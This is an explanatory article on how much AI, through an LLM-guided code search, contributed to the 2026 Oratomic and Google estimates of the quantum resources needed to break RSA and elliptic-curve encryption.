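# AI's part in the Google and Oratomic estimates for quantum code-breaking

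## The two papers and the ideas needed to follow them

A quantum computer stores information in the quantum states of physical objects such as single atoms, and for a few mathematical problems it would be vastly faster than any ordinary computer. The security of much of the world's digital communication depends on two of those problems being hard to solve. No existing machine is large or reliable enough to solve them at the sizes in everyday use, so researchers estimate how large such a machine would have to be. At the end of March 2026, two teams, one at Google and one at the Californian start-up Oratomic, published much lower estimates than earlier ones. In April, press reports said that artificial intelligence had helped, and some said it had brought forward the arrival of quantum computers that can break encryption.

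Sources differ in how much credit they give AI. Fenton (2026), in *How AI just dramatically sped up the quantum risk for Bitcoin*, called AI "the key that unlocked the latest quantum breakthrough". Ostrovsky (2026), in a TIME report titled *AI Helped Spark a Quantum Breakthrough. The World 'Is Not Prepared'*, stayed closer to what researchers had said. Members of the Oratomic team told TIME that AI was "instrumental" in developing their algorithm. Separately, several quantum computing experts said that the Oratomic and Google results together could "significantly" shorten the development of a code-breaking machine. Combining these two statements would credit AI with the whole change, but the Oratomic team was describing AI's role in its own paper only.

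The papers have different authors and solve different problems. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) is by Cain, Xu and colleagues at Oratomic, the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and Berkeley. Google's white paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), also has authors from the Ethereum cryptocurrency project, Berkeley and Stanford. According to PQShield's *Improved Quantum Attacks on Elliptic Curves* (2026), the Oratomic paper went online on 30 March and Google announced its own on 31 March. The second date is that of Google's blog post. The Quantum Insider's *Google Suggests Quantum Attacks on Cryptocurrency Encryption May Require Fewer Resources* (2026) dates the white paper itself to 30 March.

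The reports about AI followed over the next fortnight, in Quanta Magazine on 3 April, TIME on 7 April and Fenton's column in Cointelegraph Magazine on 10 April. Quanta and TIME describe the use of a language model in work on the Oratomic design.

### What the encryption protects

Public-key cryptography lets two parties communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. Each user has a pair of matching keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock a message or check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can unlock the message or produce the signature. An attacker can in principle compute the private key from the public one, so security depends on how long that would take.

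RSA, one of the two common systems, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick, but recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes longer, and at the usual key length of 2,048 binary digits no ordinary computer can do it in a useful time. The other system uses elliptic curves, which have a rule for "adding" one point on the curve to another. A user picks a secret whole number, adds an agreed starting point to itself that many times, and publishes the resulting point. An attacker can see both points and has to find the number. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter, typically 256 binary digits, for what Cain and colleagues describe as equivalent security against ordinary computers. The shorter keys are also easier for a quantum computer to break, which is why the most alarming figures of 2026 concern elliptic curves rather than RSA.

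In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. Each problem contains a hidden repeating pattern, and anyone who knows the length of the repeat can calculate the secret. Shor's algorithm finds that length in a number of steps that grows only modestly as keys get longer, so longer keys are a poor defence.

Some encryption, such as the ciphers that scramble bulk data, does not depend on factoring or elliptic curves and would survive. But two computers usually agree on the key for such a cipher by public-key methods, and an attacker who breaks those methods can get the key and read the data. Cloudflare (2026), a company that handles a large share of internet traffic, distinguishes two dangers. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. An adversary who already has the machine can impersonate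 servers or forge access credentials, which Cloudflare considers worse. For Bitcoin, a forged signature is enough to spend somebody else's coins. The remedy for both dangers is post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers and are designed to resist quantum attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for it in 2024.

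### Why one good qubit takes many bad ones

The basic unit of a quantum computer is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both. A quantum algorithm works by making these combinations reinforce or cancel one another. Stray heat, radiation or an imperfect laser pulse will disturb them.

Both papers assume hardware that makes roughly one error in every thousand operations. At that rate, a calculation of ten thousand operations would finish without an error about once in 22,000 attempts. Google's program for breaking an elliptic-curve key uses at least 70 million operations of the most resource-intensive type alone, so running Shor's algorithm at this scale requires correcting errors during the calculation.

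An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and using the majority value. This doesn't work for qubits, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and reading a qubit destroys the combination it holds. Quantum error correction, which physicists worked out in 1995 and 1996, avoids both problems by spreading the information across a group of qubits and measuring only relations within the group, such as whether certain qubits agree. The results reveal errors without revealing the stored data. An ordinary program, called the decoder, uses them to infer which errors occurred. The machine repeats this cycle for as long as the calculation runs.

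Most of the 2026 figures depend on the distinction between physical and logical qubits. A physical qubit is one error-prone piece of hardware, either a single atom or a superconducting circuit. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit whose information is spread across many physical ones. Programs need logical qubits, which engineers have to build from physical ones, so readers learn very little from a headline that gives a number of "qubits" without saying which kind.

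The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the error-correcting code. A code's encoding rate is the number of logical qubits stored divided by the number of physical data qubits that store them. The standard choice, the surface code, arranges qubits on a flat grid and connects each only to its neighbours. It is well understood and suits superconducting chips, but its encoding rate is low. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives a typical figure of a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits for each logical one. High-rate codes store many logical qubits in one shared block, and Cloudflare puts the Oratomic figure at only three or four physical qubits per logical qubit. However, the error checks in these codes must link qubits that lie far apart, which makes wiring difficult on a chip. A neutral-atom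 computer holds single atoms in place with laser light, and the same light can move one atom across the array to meet another. This movement is key to the scheme, according to Caltech's notice of the paper.

### What goes into a resource estimate

A resource estimate is a calculation of the qubits, operations and time that a quantum program would need under stated assumptions about the hardware. It has three layers.

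The top layer is the program, whose size is measured in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. This operation takes a lot of resources on error-corrected machines, so the number of Toffoli gates roughly measures how much work the program involves and how long it will run. The middle layer is the error-correcting code, which converts logical qubits into physical ones. The bottom layer is the hardware, with its error rate, speed and rules about which qubits can interact.

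Reductions from improving the program and the error-correcting code roughly multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program needs 2,000 logical qubits and the code uses 500 physical qubits for each, or 1 million in total. If one group of researchers halves the number of logical qubits and another finds a code that uses a tenth as many physical qubits for each, the total falls to 50,000.

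| Invented case | Logical qubits | Physical qubits for each | Total physical qubits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Better program only | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| Better code only | 2,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| Both | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 |

A twofold saving and a tenfold saving make a twentyfold saving. If better hardware then allowed the code to use only 25 physical qubits per logical qubit, the total would halve again, to 25,000.

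The table also shows why credit is hard to divide. The better program removes 500,000 qubits if it is applied first, but only 50,000 if it is applied after the better code. It halves the total in both cases, so its contribution is better described as a factor of two than as a number of qubits saved. Similarly, if AI helped to improve one layer, its contribution is at most that layer's factor.

Real estimates are less tidy than the table because the layers affect one another. A longer program gives errors more chances to occur, so each logical qubit has to be more reliable, which takes more physical qubits. Google's white paper cites a recent rival program that needs only about 1,100 logical qubits, fewer than either of Google's own versions, but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Running it would take a very large physical machine despite the small number of logical qubits. The choice of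 code also depends on the hardware, because some codes need connections between distant qubits that some machines cannot make.

Running time is a separate measure from the number of qubits or gates. A program with 100 million Toffoli gates takes about 28 hours if the machine completes one every millisecond, but under 17 minutes if it completes one every ten microseconds. Google's authors put the basic operations of neutral atoms at two to three orders of magnitude slower than those of superconducting circuits, so a neutral-atom machine with far fewer qubits can still take longer to break a code.

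The estimates also depend heavily on their hardware assumptions. Jeff Thompson, a Princeton physicist who runs a competing neutral-atom company, told Ostrovsky that shrinking the computer is "very easy" if "you just assume better qubits". His warning is fair for all such estimates, since each describes a machine that nobody has built. Two estimates are comparable only where their assumptions match.

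### The two headline figures

Cain and colleagues estimate that as few as about 10,000 atoms could run Shor's algorithm against the key sizes in common use, though with so few atoms, breaking even an elliptic-curve key would take years. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google's announcement of its paper, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes.

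The two teams assume different hardware and different error-correcting codes, and most of their improvements are in different layers, so the fifty-fold gap between their estimates does not mean Oratomic is fifty times ahead on the same problem. Oratomic's improvement is mainly in the error-correcting code, which stores logical qubits in very few atoms and still allows calculations with them. Google's is mainly in the program, a more efficient version of Shor's algorithm for elliptic curves. Google then estimated the resources this program would need with a form of the ordinary surface code.

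For their elliptic-curve estimates, Cain and colleagues also took the program from Google's paper and calculated what running it on their own architecture would require. Oratomic's elliptic-curve figures therefore already include Google's saving, and the kind of compounding shown in the invented table actually happened within a single week. Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who had no part in either paper, likewise combined the results in a blog post of 1 April, *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. He wrote that they change the numbers but not the principles of quantum computing, and that their effect on Bitcoin's security becomes clear when one considers them together.

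Both figures were well beyond the hardware available that spring. Physics World gives 105 physical qubits for Willow, Google's leading processor. The largest neutral-atom array, from the laboratory of Oratomic co-founder Manuel Endres, held 6,100 qubits, fairly close to 10,000, but had not yet performed any computation.

### What the claim needs

For AI to have brought code-breaking quantum computers closer, three things have to be true:

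1. AI improved a design, such as an error-correcting code or a program, beyond what the researchers would have reached without it in the same time.
2. The improved design made the estimate smaller.
3. The smaller estimate moved the date at which informed people expect a working machine.

An AI system might find a better error-correcting code without reducing the total resources much, because most of them are needed in another layer. An estimate of those resources might fall tenfold without changing the date when a quantum computer could break encryption, if the hard part is getting thousands of atoms to work together for days rather than the number of atoms.

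A falling estimate is also weak evidence of AI's involvement, because estimates were falling long before language models could have contributed. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* reports that physicists at first expected to need billions of qubits. By 2019 the figure for RSA was 20 million, roughly a hundredfold lower, and in 2025 it dropped below one million. Evidence of AI's involvement therefore has to come from what it did in particular pieces of work.

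Going from the estimates to a date for code-breaking is the least certain step. Aaronson guessed that the two papers together brought that date forward by "maybe a year", but he said no one knows how many years away it was to begin with.

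## How the Oratomic estimate reached about 10,000 atoms

Cain and colleagues worked out three designs for a neutral-atom computer, which they call space-efficient, balanced and time-efficient. They estimated what each would need to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key and a 2,048-bit RSA key. The figure of 10,000 atoms in the paper's title is for the space-efficient design. Breaking an elliptic-curve key in ten days would require the time-efficient design, which uses more than two and a half times as many atoms.

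| Design | Key | Atoms | Time to break one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space-efficient | 256-bit elliptic curve | 9,739 | about 3 years |
| Balanced | 256-bit elliptic curve | 11,961 | about 264 days |
| Time-efficient | 256-bit elliptic curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Space-efficient | RSA-2048 | 11,033 | about 120 years |
| Balanced | RSA-2048 | 13,255 | about 28 years |
| Time-efficient | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | about 97 days |

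Physics World reported the times of three years and 120 years. The 28 years follows from the number of steps that Cain and colleagues count for each Toffoli gate. They give the 26,000-atom runtime as "just a few days" in their abstract, but the calculation in the body of the paper comes to 10 days.

The team took its RSA programs from other researchers, as it did with Google's program for elliptic curves. It used Craig Gidney's 2025 program for the two smaller designs and an older one by Gidney and Martin Ekerå for the time-efficient design.

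### What the atoms are for

In the space-efficient and balanced designs, the atoms fall into four zones.

| Zone | Space-efficient, elliptic curve | Balanced, elliptic curve | Space-efficient, RSA | Balanced, RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5,913 | 5,913 | 7,177 | 7,177 |
| Processor | 367 | 1,609 | 367 | 1,609 |
| Resource states | 2,565 | 2,565 | 2,565 | 2,565 |
| Operations | 894 | 1,874 | 924 | 1,904 |
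| Total | 9,739 | 11,961 | 11,033 | 13,255 |

The memory is the largest zone, with about 60% of the atoms in the smallest machine, and it provides most of the saving. It holds every logical qubit of the program in one block of a high-rate code, which the team found with an AI-assisted computer search. The smaller version of the block stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 data atoms, and the larger stores 1,480 in 5,278.

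How well a code protects its data depends largely on its distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can corrupt the data undetected. A surface code with a distance of 20 uses 400 data qubits per logical qubit. The smaller memory block, whose distance is at most 20, uses fewer than four data qubits per logical qubit.

The memory count also includes the atoms that carry out the error checks. The estimate assumes that the machine runs the two kinds of check one after the other with the same atoms. Using separate atoms for each kind would add about 1,600 atoms to the smaller memory.

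Calculating inside such a dense block is difficult because the logical qubits share the same atoms, and a complicated operation on a few of them would need more helper atoms as the block gets larger. The machine therefore moves a few logical qubits at a time into a much smaller processor block, works on them there and moves them back. The processor has room for 10 logical qubits in the space-efficient design and 148 in the balanced design.

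Both the transfers and the calculations use code surgery, in which the machine temporarily links blocks through helper atoms and measures a joint property of the logical qubits. Different operations need different arrangements of helpers. On a chip, engineers would have to build and wire each arrangement separately. With movable atoms, the machine needs only one pool of helpers, large enough for the largest arrangement. This pool makes up the operations zone.

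Surgery alone cannot perform a Toffoli gate. Each gate also uses up a special three-qubit state, which a zone of 2,565 atoms prepares in advance. The zone makes ten states in about 120 rounds of error checks, faster than the rest of the machine can use them, so the preparation adds no time to the estimate. The zone has the same number of atoms in all four columns, and makes up more than a quarter of the smallest machine's total.

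### Three, five or ten atoms per logical qubit

Press and university accounts give fewer atoms per logical qubit than these totals imply. Ostrovsky reported three, against 100 to 1,000 in other atomic machines, and Caltech said "five or so". Both numbers are roughly right for the memory alone. The smaller block stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 data atoms, or about 3.6 atoms each. Including the atoms for the error checks brings the total to 5,913, or 4.8 per logical qubit, which fits Caltech's number. The whole balanced machine has 11,961 atoms, or 9.8 per logical qubit.

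The relevant figure for the size of a computer is 9.8. Multiplying 1,224 by three instead would give a machine of fewer than 3,700 atoms, less than a third of the balanced total. Storage that is about a hundred times more compact than a surface code does not make the computer a hundred times smaller, because the zones around the memory hold about half the atoms in the balanced design and the dense code does not shrink them.

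A surface code with a distance of 20 has an encoding rate of 0.25%. *10,000 Qubits to Run Shor's Algorithm* (Ivezic, 2026) mistakenly puts the rate of surface codes at about 4%, and explains the saving as a move from these to new codes with a rate of about 30%. That would save a factor of only seven or eight. In the paper by Cain and colleagues, 4% is the rate of the small block that serves as a processor in the space-efficient design.

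Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that multiplying logical qubits by an average ratio of this kind does not properly account for routing, the extra qubits and time needed to bring distant logical qubits together. They instead assigned physical qubits to tasks and scheduled the main parts of an RSA calculation on a different kind of hardware. Their machine has about 16 physical qubits for each logical one, although it too stores its data in a high-rate code. Cain and colleagues do include atoms for surgery, but they estimate running time from an average time per Toffoli gate rather than a complete schedule.

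### Why the smallest machine takes years

The Oratomic estimate assumes the machine completes one round of error checks, or cycle, every millisecond. A surgery operation has to repeat the checks about 13 times to give a reliable result, so it lasts about 13 milliseconds. In the balanced design, an average Toffoli gate in Google's elliptic-curve program takes 19 of these operations, or about a quarter of a second. The version of the program that fits in the smaller memory has roughly 90 million Toffoli gates. Running them one after another takes 264 days.

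The space-efficient design uses 2,222 fewer atoms than the balanced one, mainly because its processor is smaller, but it is much slower. The processor has room for only 10 logical qubits, so the machine spends much of its time moving data in and out of memory, and an average Toffoli gate takes 72 surgery operations, compared with 19 in the balanced design. For RSA the counts are 43 and 10, which is why the space-efficient design takes 120 years and the balanced one about 28. There seems to be little reason for anyone able to build the smaller machine not to add the other 2,222 atoms.

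The time-efficient design is fast because it performs many Toffoli gates at once, up to 130 for elliptic curves and up to 1,160 for RSA. It uses a little over twice as many atoms as the balanced design and breaks an elliptic-curve key about 26 times faster. Multiplying atoms by days gives a rough measure of the total work, which is more than 10 million atom-days for the space-efficient design behind the headline, about 3 million for the balanced design and 260,000 for the time-efficient one.

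Earlier estimates with the same one-millisecond cycle are a fairer comparison than Google's superconducting machine. Cain and colleagues cite a surface-code design that would factor an RSA-2048 number in about a week with 19 million atoms, and a high-rate design from February 2026 that would take a year with 1.1 million qubits. Their own time-efficient machine would use 102,000 atoms and take 97 days, which makes it smaller and faster than the February design but still slower than the surface-code machine.

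### What the designs take for granted

The smallest machine needs a lower error rate than the 0.1% that all three designs assume. At 0.1%, the smaller memory block would fail about once in 10 billion cycles, according to the paper. A 264-day calculation runs for about 23 billion cycles, so it would probably fail before it finished. An attacker could check the answer and try again, but every attempt would take another 264 days. The paper puts the error rate needed for a 90% chance of success in the balanced design at 0.07% with the smaller memory or 0.093% with the larger one. The space-efficient design runs for about four times as long and would need a slightly lower error rate still. With errors near 0.1%, a more realistic figure for elliptic curves is about 13,000 atoms.

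Jeff Thompson, the Princeton physicist with a competing company, told Ostrovsky that many of the paper's assumptions are "untested". His objection is not very strong on the error rate alone, since several companies already had devices with hundreds of qubits and error rates of around 0.1% on two-qubit operations, according to a comment by Aaronson under his own blog post. But nobody had tested whether 10,000 atoms could keep to that rate, or a better one, through months of continuous calculation.

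A failure rate of one in 10 billion cycles is also too low to simulate directly. The team simulated its codes at higher physical error rates, where failures are common enough to count, and extended the trend to lower rates. For the processor blocks, the simulated failure rate fell faster than theory allows at very low error rates, so the team used a shallower line, which gives a more cautious figure. But the correct slope depends on the code's distance, for which the team has only an upper limit. It searched for damaging combinations of errors in at least 25,000 trials for each of the two types of error, but such a search cannot rule out a worse combination than those it finds.

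Storage in this design has been tested more thoroughly than surgery. The team simulated surgery on the smallest block, which has 248 data atoms, and found a failure rate within a factor of ten of the rate for the same block at rest. It expects larger blocks to behave similarly but left those simulations for later, and it used the memory's failure rate as an approximation for the whole machine. Ivezic considers surgery the real bottleneck and quotes the paper's description of its construction as "a theoretically consistent existence proof". His emphasis seems right, because if surgery on the larger blocks turned out to be much less reliable, the machine would need more atoms or more time, however good the memory was.

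The simulated errors also occur only when the machine prepares, links or reads atoms, with no separate allowance for errors while atoms wait or travel. On the other hand, according to the paper, at least half of the errors in real machines are lost atoms, and a detectable loss is easier to correct than an error at an unknown position.

The one-millisecond cycle is a target that no machine had reached at this scale. According to Ivezic, systems in early 2026 took several milliseconds per cycle with far fewer atoms. Cain and colleagues put ordinary readout at about one millisecond, which would leave no time in the cycle to move atoms, though they cite an experiment that reduced readout to about a microsecond. Runtimes are proportional to cycle time, so with a three-millisecond cycle the ten-day calculation would take a month and the 264-day calculation more than two years.

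Later work makes the one-millisecond target look difficult but not unreasonable. In August 2026 Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture and Compilation Co-Design for High-Rate Quantum Product Codes*, studied how to plan the movement of atoms during error checks. Good plans are hard to find because movement takes up most of each cycle and atoms that share a set of laser controls cannot pass one another. For a related family of codes, their planning software allowed cycles 30 to 42 times faster than a general-purpose program did, and about four to six times faster than an earlier specialised method. A machine with a poor plan could therefore miss the target by a wide margin. The largest codes in their main tests had about 2,500 data atoms, compared with 4,350 in the smaller Oratomic memory. Qian Xu, a lead author of the Oratomic paper, also co-wrote this study, so it is not an independent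 check.

The ten-day and 97-day figures also assume that the machine can perform surgery on many logical qubits at once. Researchers had designed such operations for related codes, with up to hundreds of simultaneous measurements, but the numerical tests that Cain and colleagues cite covered only about ten. The team did not lay out the full calculation for this design. They worked out how much faster addition, a common subroutine, would run with parallel gates, and assumed that the rest of the program would speed up by about as much. They also relied on codes with encoding rates of 20% to 30% from a paper still in preparation. They call the estimates preliminary and give a range for the number of helper atoms, which could raise the totals to about 31,000 atoms for elliptic curves and 130,000 for RSA.

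Maria Violaris, a physicist at the company Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that the space-efficient design mostly assumes things that leading laboratories have shown to work individually, whereas the time-efficient one "relies on more speculative assumptions that need future innovation". The space-efficient design would take three years to break a single elliptic-curve key, so only the more speculative design would be useful to an attacker.

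### Later estimates and the authors' stake

The paper had not been peer reviewed when TIME and Physics World reported on it in April. In May, *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) still cited it as a preprint. That study estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take half a million atomic qubits, about five times as many as Oratomic's time-efficient machine. Estimates for this broad type of hardware had therefore not settled near 10,000, or even 100,000.

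In October, Pappalardo and colleagues published a much more favourable estimate for cat qubits, superconducting circuits that make one of the two basic types of error extremely rare. They calculated that 22,593 cat qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number in 3.14 days. Their cycle is a thousand times shorter than Oratomic's, and they assume that the rare type of error never occurs during the calculation. For that, each qubit would have to go about a century without one, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured. They estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits if each went about an hour between such errors. Thompson's complaint about assuming better qubits applies more strongly here than to the Oratomic paper, which assumes atoms much closer to existing ones.

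Cain and colleagues do not expect the number of atoms to keep falling at the same pace. Better codes might halve it, they write, but much larger reductions would probably require a smaller program or more accurate atoms. Aaronson also noted that a machine needs at least enough qubits to write down the key, so the number can fall by at most a factor of about a hundred. Cain and colleagues think further research could cut the runtime more, by at least another factor of ten. The number of atoms may be the easier requirement to meet. In November 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Trapping 11 thousand atoms in a tweezer array* that they had held more atoms than the smallest design needs, though computing with atoms is much harder than trapping them.

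The Oratomic paper has nine authors, all of whom own shares in the company. Oratomic had raised $775 million by October 2026, at a valuation of $5.5 billion, according to *Oratomic raises $475M for neutral-atom quantum computing, Universal Quantum nets $100M+* (Dotson, 2026). Several of the outside commentators also have commercial interests. Thompson and Violaris work for other hardware companies, Ivezic runs a quantum consulting firm, and most of Pappalardo's co-authors work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. These interests matter less for the memory codes, which Cain and colleagues published in full and other researchers can test, than for the ten-day runtime, which relies on codes that were not in the paper.

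## What the Oratomic team says AI did

Almost all the public evidence about AI's part in the Oratomic design comes from three of the paper's nine authors, who spoke to TIME about a week after the paper went online. Dolev Bluvstein, Oratomic's chief executive, told the magazine there was "no question that we used AI to accelerate this development".

Robert Huang said the team's key algorithms had at first performed "about 1,000 times worse", which was too poor for the design to work. He tried OpenEvolve, a free tool that uses large language models to improve programs, though he did not expect it to find anything useful. By his account, the AI tried thousands of ideas, combined earlier scientific results in a "novel way" and showed a grasp of quite obscure branches of quantum computing. He thought that without it the team would probably have tried a few ideas, seen them fail and decided that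 "the whole thing is not possible".

John Preskill, a Caltech physicist and pioneer of the field, was surprised by how far the number of qubits needed had fallen. But he said people were still the main drivers of the research, because they asked the questions and guided the AI towards useful answers.

The order of events fits Preskill's description, since people set the goal before the AI search began and checked its results afterwards. According to Quanta Magazine, Bluvstein and Madelyn Cain, the paper's first author, came to Caltech in the summer of 2025 already asking how small a code-breaking quantum computer could be. A few months before March 2026, Huang told a friend at Google that he had been using AI and seeing "lots of crazy results". The team then spent months checking the AI's algorithm before making it public.

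Bluvstein and Huang made slightly different claims. Bluvstein spoke of AI accelerating research, which means reaching the same result sooner. Huang's account implies that this team would not have reached it at all without AI, though another group might have. A subheading in the TIME article, "Without AI, 'this whole thing would not work'", makes Huang's claim sound firmer than it was. In the article itself, those words describe the early algorithms, and Huang separately guessed that the team would "likely" have given up.

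### How the search works

OpenEvolve runs an LLM-guided evolutionary search. A language model rewrites programs, an automatic test called the evaluator scores them, and the best ones go back to the model for more rewriting. People supply the evaluator and a starting program, which can be poor. The loop then runs by itself for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

Older evolutionary methods changed candidates at random, as mutation changes genes. This works badly on program text because most random changes stop the program from running. A language model can borrow from methods in its training data, and the programs it changes usually still run. *Large-Language-Model Discovery of Quantum LDPC Codes through Structured Concept Evolution* (2026) describes the model as the "mutation operator".

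Suppose the task is to pack parcels into as few boxes as possible, with at most 10 kg in each box. The evaluator runs each program on two lists of parcels and counts the boxes. In order of arrival, the parcels on the first list weigh 7, 4, 7, 4, 6, 3, 6 and 3 kg, and those on the second weigh 4, 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3 kg. The starting program fills one box at a time. When a parcel does not fit, the program closes the box for good and opens another.

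| Program | Method | Boxes, first list | Boxes, second list | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fill one box at a time | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A | Try every open box before opening a new one | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| B | Same as A, but pack the heaviest parcels first | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| C | Put every parcel in one box | 1 | 1 | Rejected |
| D | Pack by both A and B, and keep the better result for each list | 4 | 2 | 6 |

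The language model receives the starting program and its score of eight, then writes programs A, B and C. C uses the fewest boxes but breaks the weight limit, so the evaluator rejects it. A and B tie at seven and do well on different lists, so the search keeps both. In the next round the model receives both and writes D, which needs six boxes. The parcels weigh 60 kg in all, so no program can do better on these lists.

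The search depends on an accurate evaluator. Without the weight check, program C would have ranked first and the later rounds would have refined a useless idea. The flaw in C is obvious, but a similar flaw in a research problem might take an expert weeks to find. That is a good reason for the months of verification Huang described, which have to be subtracted from whatever time the AI saved.

A good result also doesn't prove that the task needed a language model. The eight parcels on the first list can arrive in only 2,520 orders, and an ordinary program could try them all in well under a second and find one that fills exactly four boxes. Real research problems have far too many possibilities for that, but many conventional search methods don't try everything. A fair test would give one of these methods the same evaluator and a similar amount of computing time.

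Google DeepMind developed this kind of search in two systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*, Kohli explains that FunSearch needed a researcher to provide a template, then searched for a few lines of code to go in it, testing a very large number of candidates. AlphaEvolve, he says, can rewrite whole programs and needs far fewer tests. According to IBM Research, OpenEvolve builds on techniques from both. It is open source, so other groups could also have used the system Huang relied on.

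### Where AI entered the design

Ostrovsky reported that the draft paper did not mention using AI to derive its key results. However, in one sentence in an appendix, Cain and colleagues write that they found four of their error-correcting codes with an "LLM-assisted heuristic computer search". Either Ostrovsky did not count this sentence or the team added it later. The abstract does not mention AI and credits the result to high-rate codes, efficient logical operations and circuit design. The team used the same abstract for an invited talk at the American Physical Society.

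Three of the four codes are memory blocks of different sizes, two of which appear in the final designs. The fourth is the processor block of the balanced design. The zones that use these codes hold about 61% of the atoms in the smallest machine and 63% in the balanced one. The smallest machine's processor uses a code that other researchers had already published, and the same code helps to prepare the machine's resource states. The surgery methods are adapted from existing ones, and the elliptic-curve program is Google's. Huang's "key algorithms" may include more than the four codes, but the appendix sentence links only the codes to a language model.

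The older code, which has a similar distance, gives a rough idea of how much the new memory saves. It stores 10 logical qubits in 367 atoms, including those for error checks, so storing 1,224 would take 123 blocks and about 45,000 atoms, compared with 5,913 in the Oratomic memory. The smallest machine would then need about 49,000 atoms in total rather than 9,739, or roughly five times as many.

The density behind that factor of five comes mostly from a family of codes that researchers already knew, so crediting AI with the whole factor would be too generous. Qian Xu, one of the paper's lead authors, had proposed using this family with movable atoms in work published in 2024. A formula gives the minimum number of logical qubits that a code in the family will store, based on the code's dimensions. For the smaller memory block this minimum is 1,200, and the code that the search found stores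 1,224, only 2% more.

Unless the AI also suggested the dimensions, its main contribution was probably to find a code in the family that protects its data well. This could still have been essential, because codes with the same dimensions can differ greatly in how well they correct errors, and a dense code that fails too often is no use for a calculation lasting months. If the team had found only weaker codes, it would have needed larger blocks, more accurate atoms or a different design. Huang's statement that the early versions did not work fits this explanation, though he did not tell TIME what was wrong with them.

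### The factors of 1,000 and 100

In the TIME article, Huang's factor of 1,000 is about how some algorithms performed before the team improved them. The factor of 100 is Ostrovsky's figure for the reduction in atoms per logical qubit.

MindStudio's *John Preskill's Quantum Paper Used an Open-Source LLM Optimizer* credits OpenEvolve in its headline with making algorithms 1,000 times better, and in its opening with a significant part of the drop in qubits. Huang did say that the algorithms started out about 1,000 times worse, but Ostrovsky reported only that the AI's proposals "significantly" improved some of the most important ones, so the researchers may have closed part of the gap themselves. Pasadena Now's *New Pasadena Startup Launches Quest to Build Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computer* (2026) attributes the hundredfold reduction to the team's new approach to error correction, which is closer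 to what the paper supports.

Huang did not say what had improved a thousandfold. If it was how often a code fails, the improvement need not have saved many atoms. For example, the smallest of the paper's memory codes stores 744 logical qubits in 2,610 data atoms and fails about once in 10 million cycles when the hardware's error rate is 0.1%. The middle one stores 1,224 in 4,350 and fails about once in 10 billion cycles. That makes it a thousand times more reliable, but both use about 3.5 data atoms per logical qubit. If Huang meant the speed of a program, the improvement might not have changed the number of atoms at all.

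The hundredfold reduction is also a poor measure of AI's contribution, because much of it was possible without the new codes. The older code in the Oratomic machine has a distance of at most 18 and uses about 25 data atoms per logical qubit. A surface code with a distance of 18 uses 324, about 13 times as many. Going from 25 atoms to about 3.6 is a further sevenfold reduction, and the AI-assisted search could have contributed only to this part. Even this part is due mostly to the known family of codes and to atoms that can move far enough to carry out the codes' error checks.

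### The missing record

Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that the team planned to publish a follow-up describing its use of AI, but did not give a date. Before publishing the paper, the team had briefed US government officials and thought carefully about which parts of its methods it could responsibly release. Ostrovsky does not say whether this was why the paper included so little about AI.

The paper prints these codes in full, so security would be a strange reason to hide how the team found them. It would be a better reason to withhold the search method, which might find more efficient codes for a machine that can break encryption. A company with competitors would also have a commercial reason to withhold the method. The team's public statements don't show which concern mattered more.

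The sentence in the appendix cites a work in preparation, *Atlas of atomic fault-tolerant quantum memory*, credited to Caltech and Oratomic. This may be the follow-up Bluvstein meant. Cain and colleagues also cite it for the codes behind their ten-day estimate, so in March neither the account of the AI search nor an important part of the fastest design was public.

The promised account of the AI work does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, though some of the codes probably have. In August, *Mitten Codes* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on a new family of codes from Caltech and Oratomic, one of which stores 195 logical qubits in 975 data atoms. That fits the March paper's description of forthcoming codes with more than 100 logical qubits and an encoding rate of 20%. Simulations of surgery on the new codes produced two failures in 15 billion operations. These results make the ten-day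 design more credible, but a code's performance cannot show whether people, a conventional program or a language model found it.

Here is what an outside researcher would need to judge the claim about AI, and how much of it the team has made public.

| Needed | Public so far |
|---|---|
| The parts of the design that AI improved | Four codes, plus unspecified "key algorithms" |
| The language models used | OpenEvolve, which works with models such as Gemini and Claude |
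| The number of candidates tried | Thousands of ideas, according to TIME |
| What the factor of 1,000 measures | Nothing |
| The best result from a conventional search | Nothing |

The last item matters most. If a conventional search with the same evaluator had found a code nearly as good in a week, the language model would have saved the team only a week. If several well-designed searches had failed after months of computing, Huang's belief that the project depended on AI would be much easier to accept. A single comparison might not be enough, because one lucky run can make either method look better than it is.

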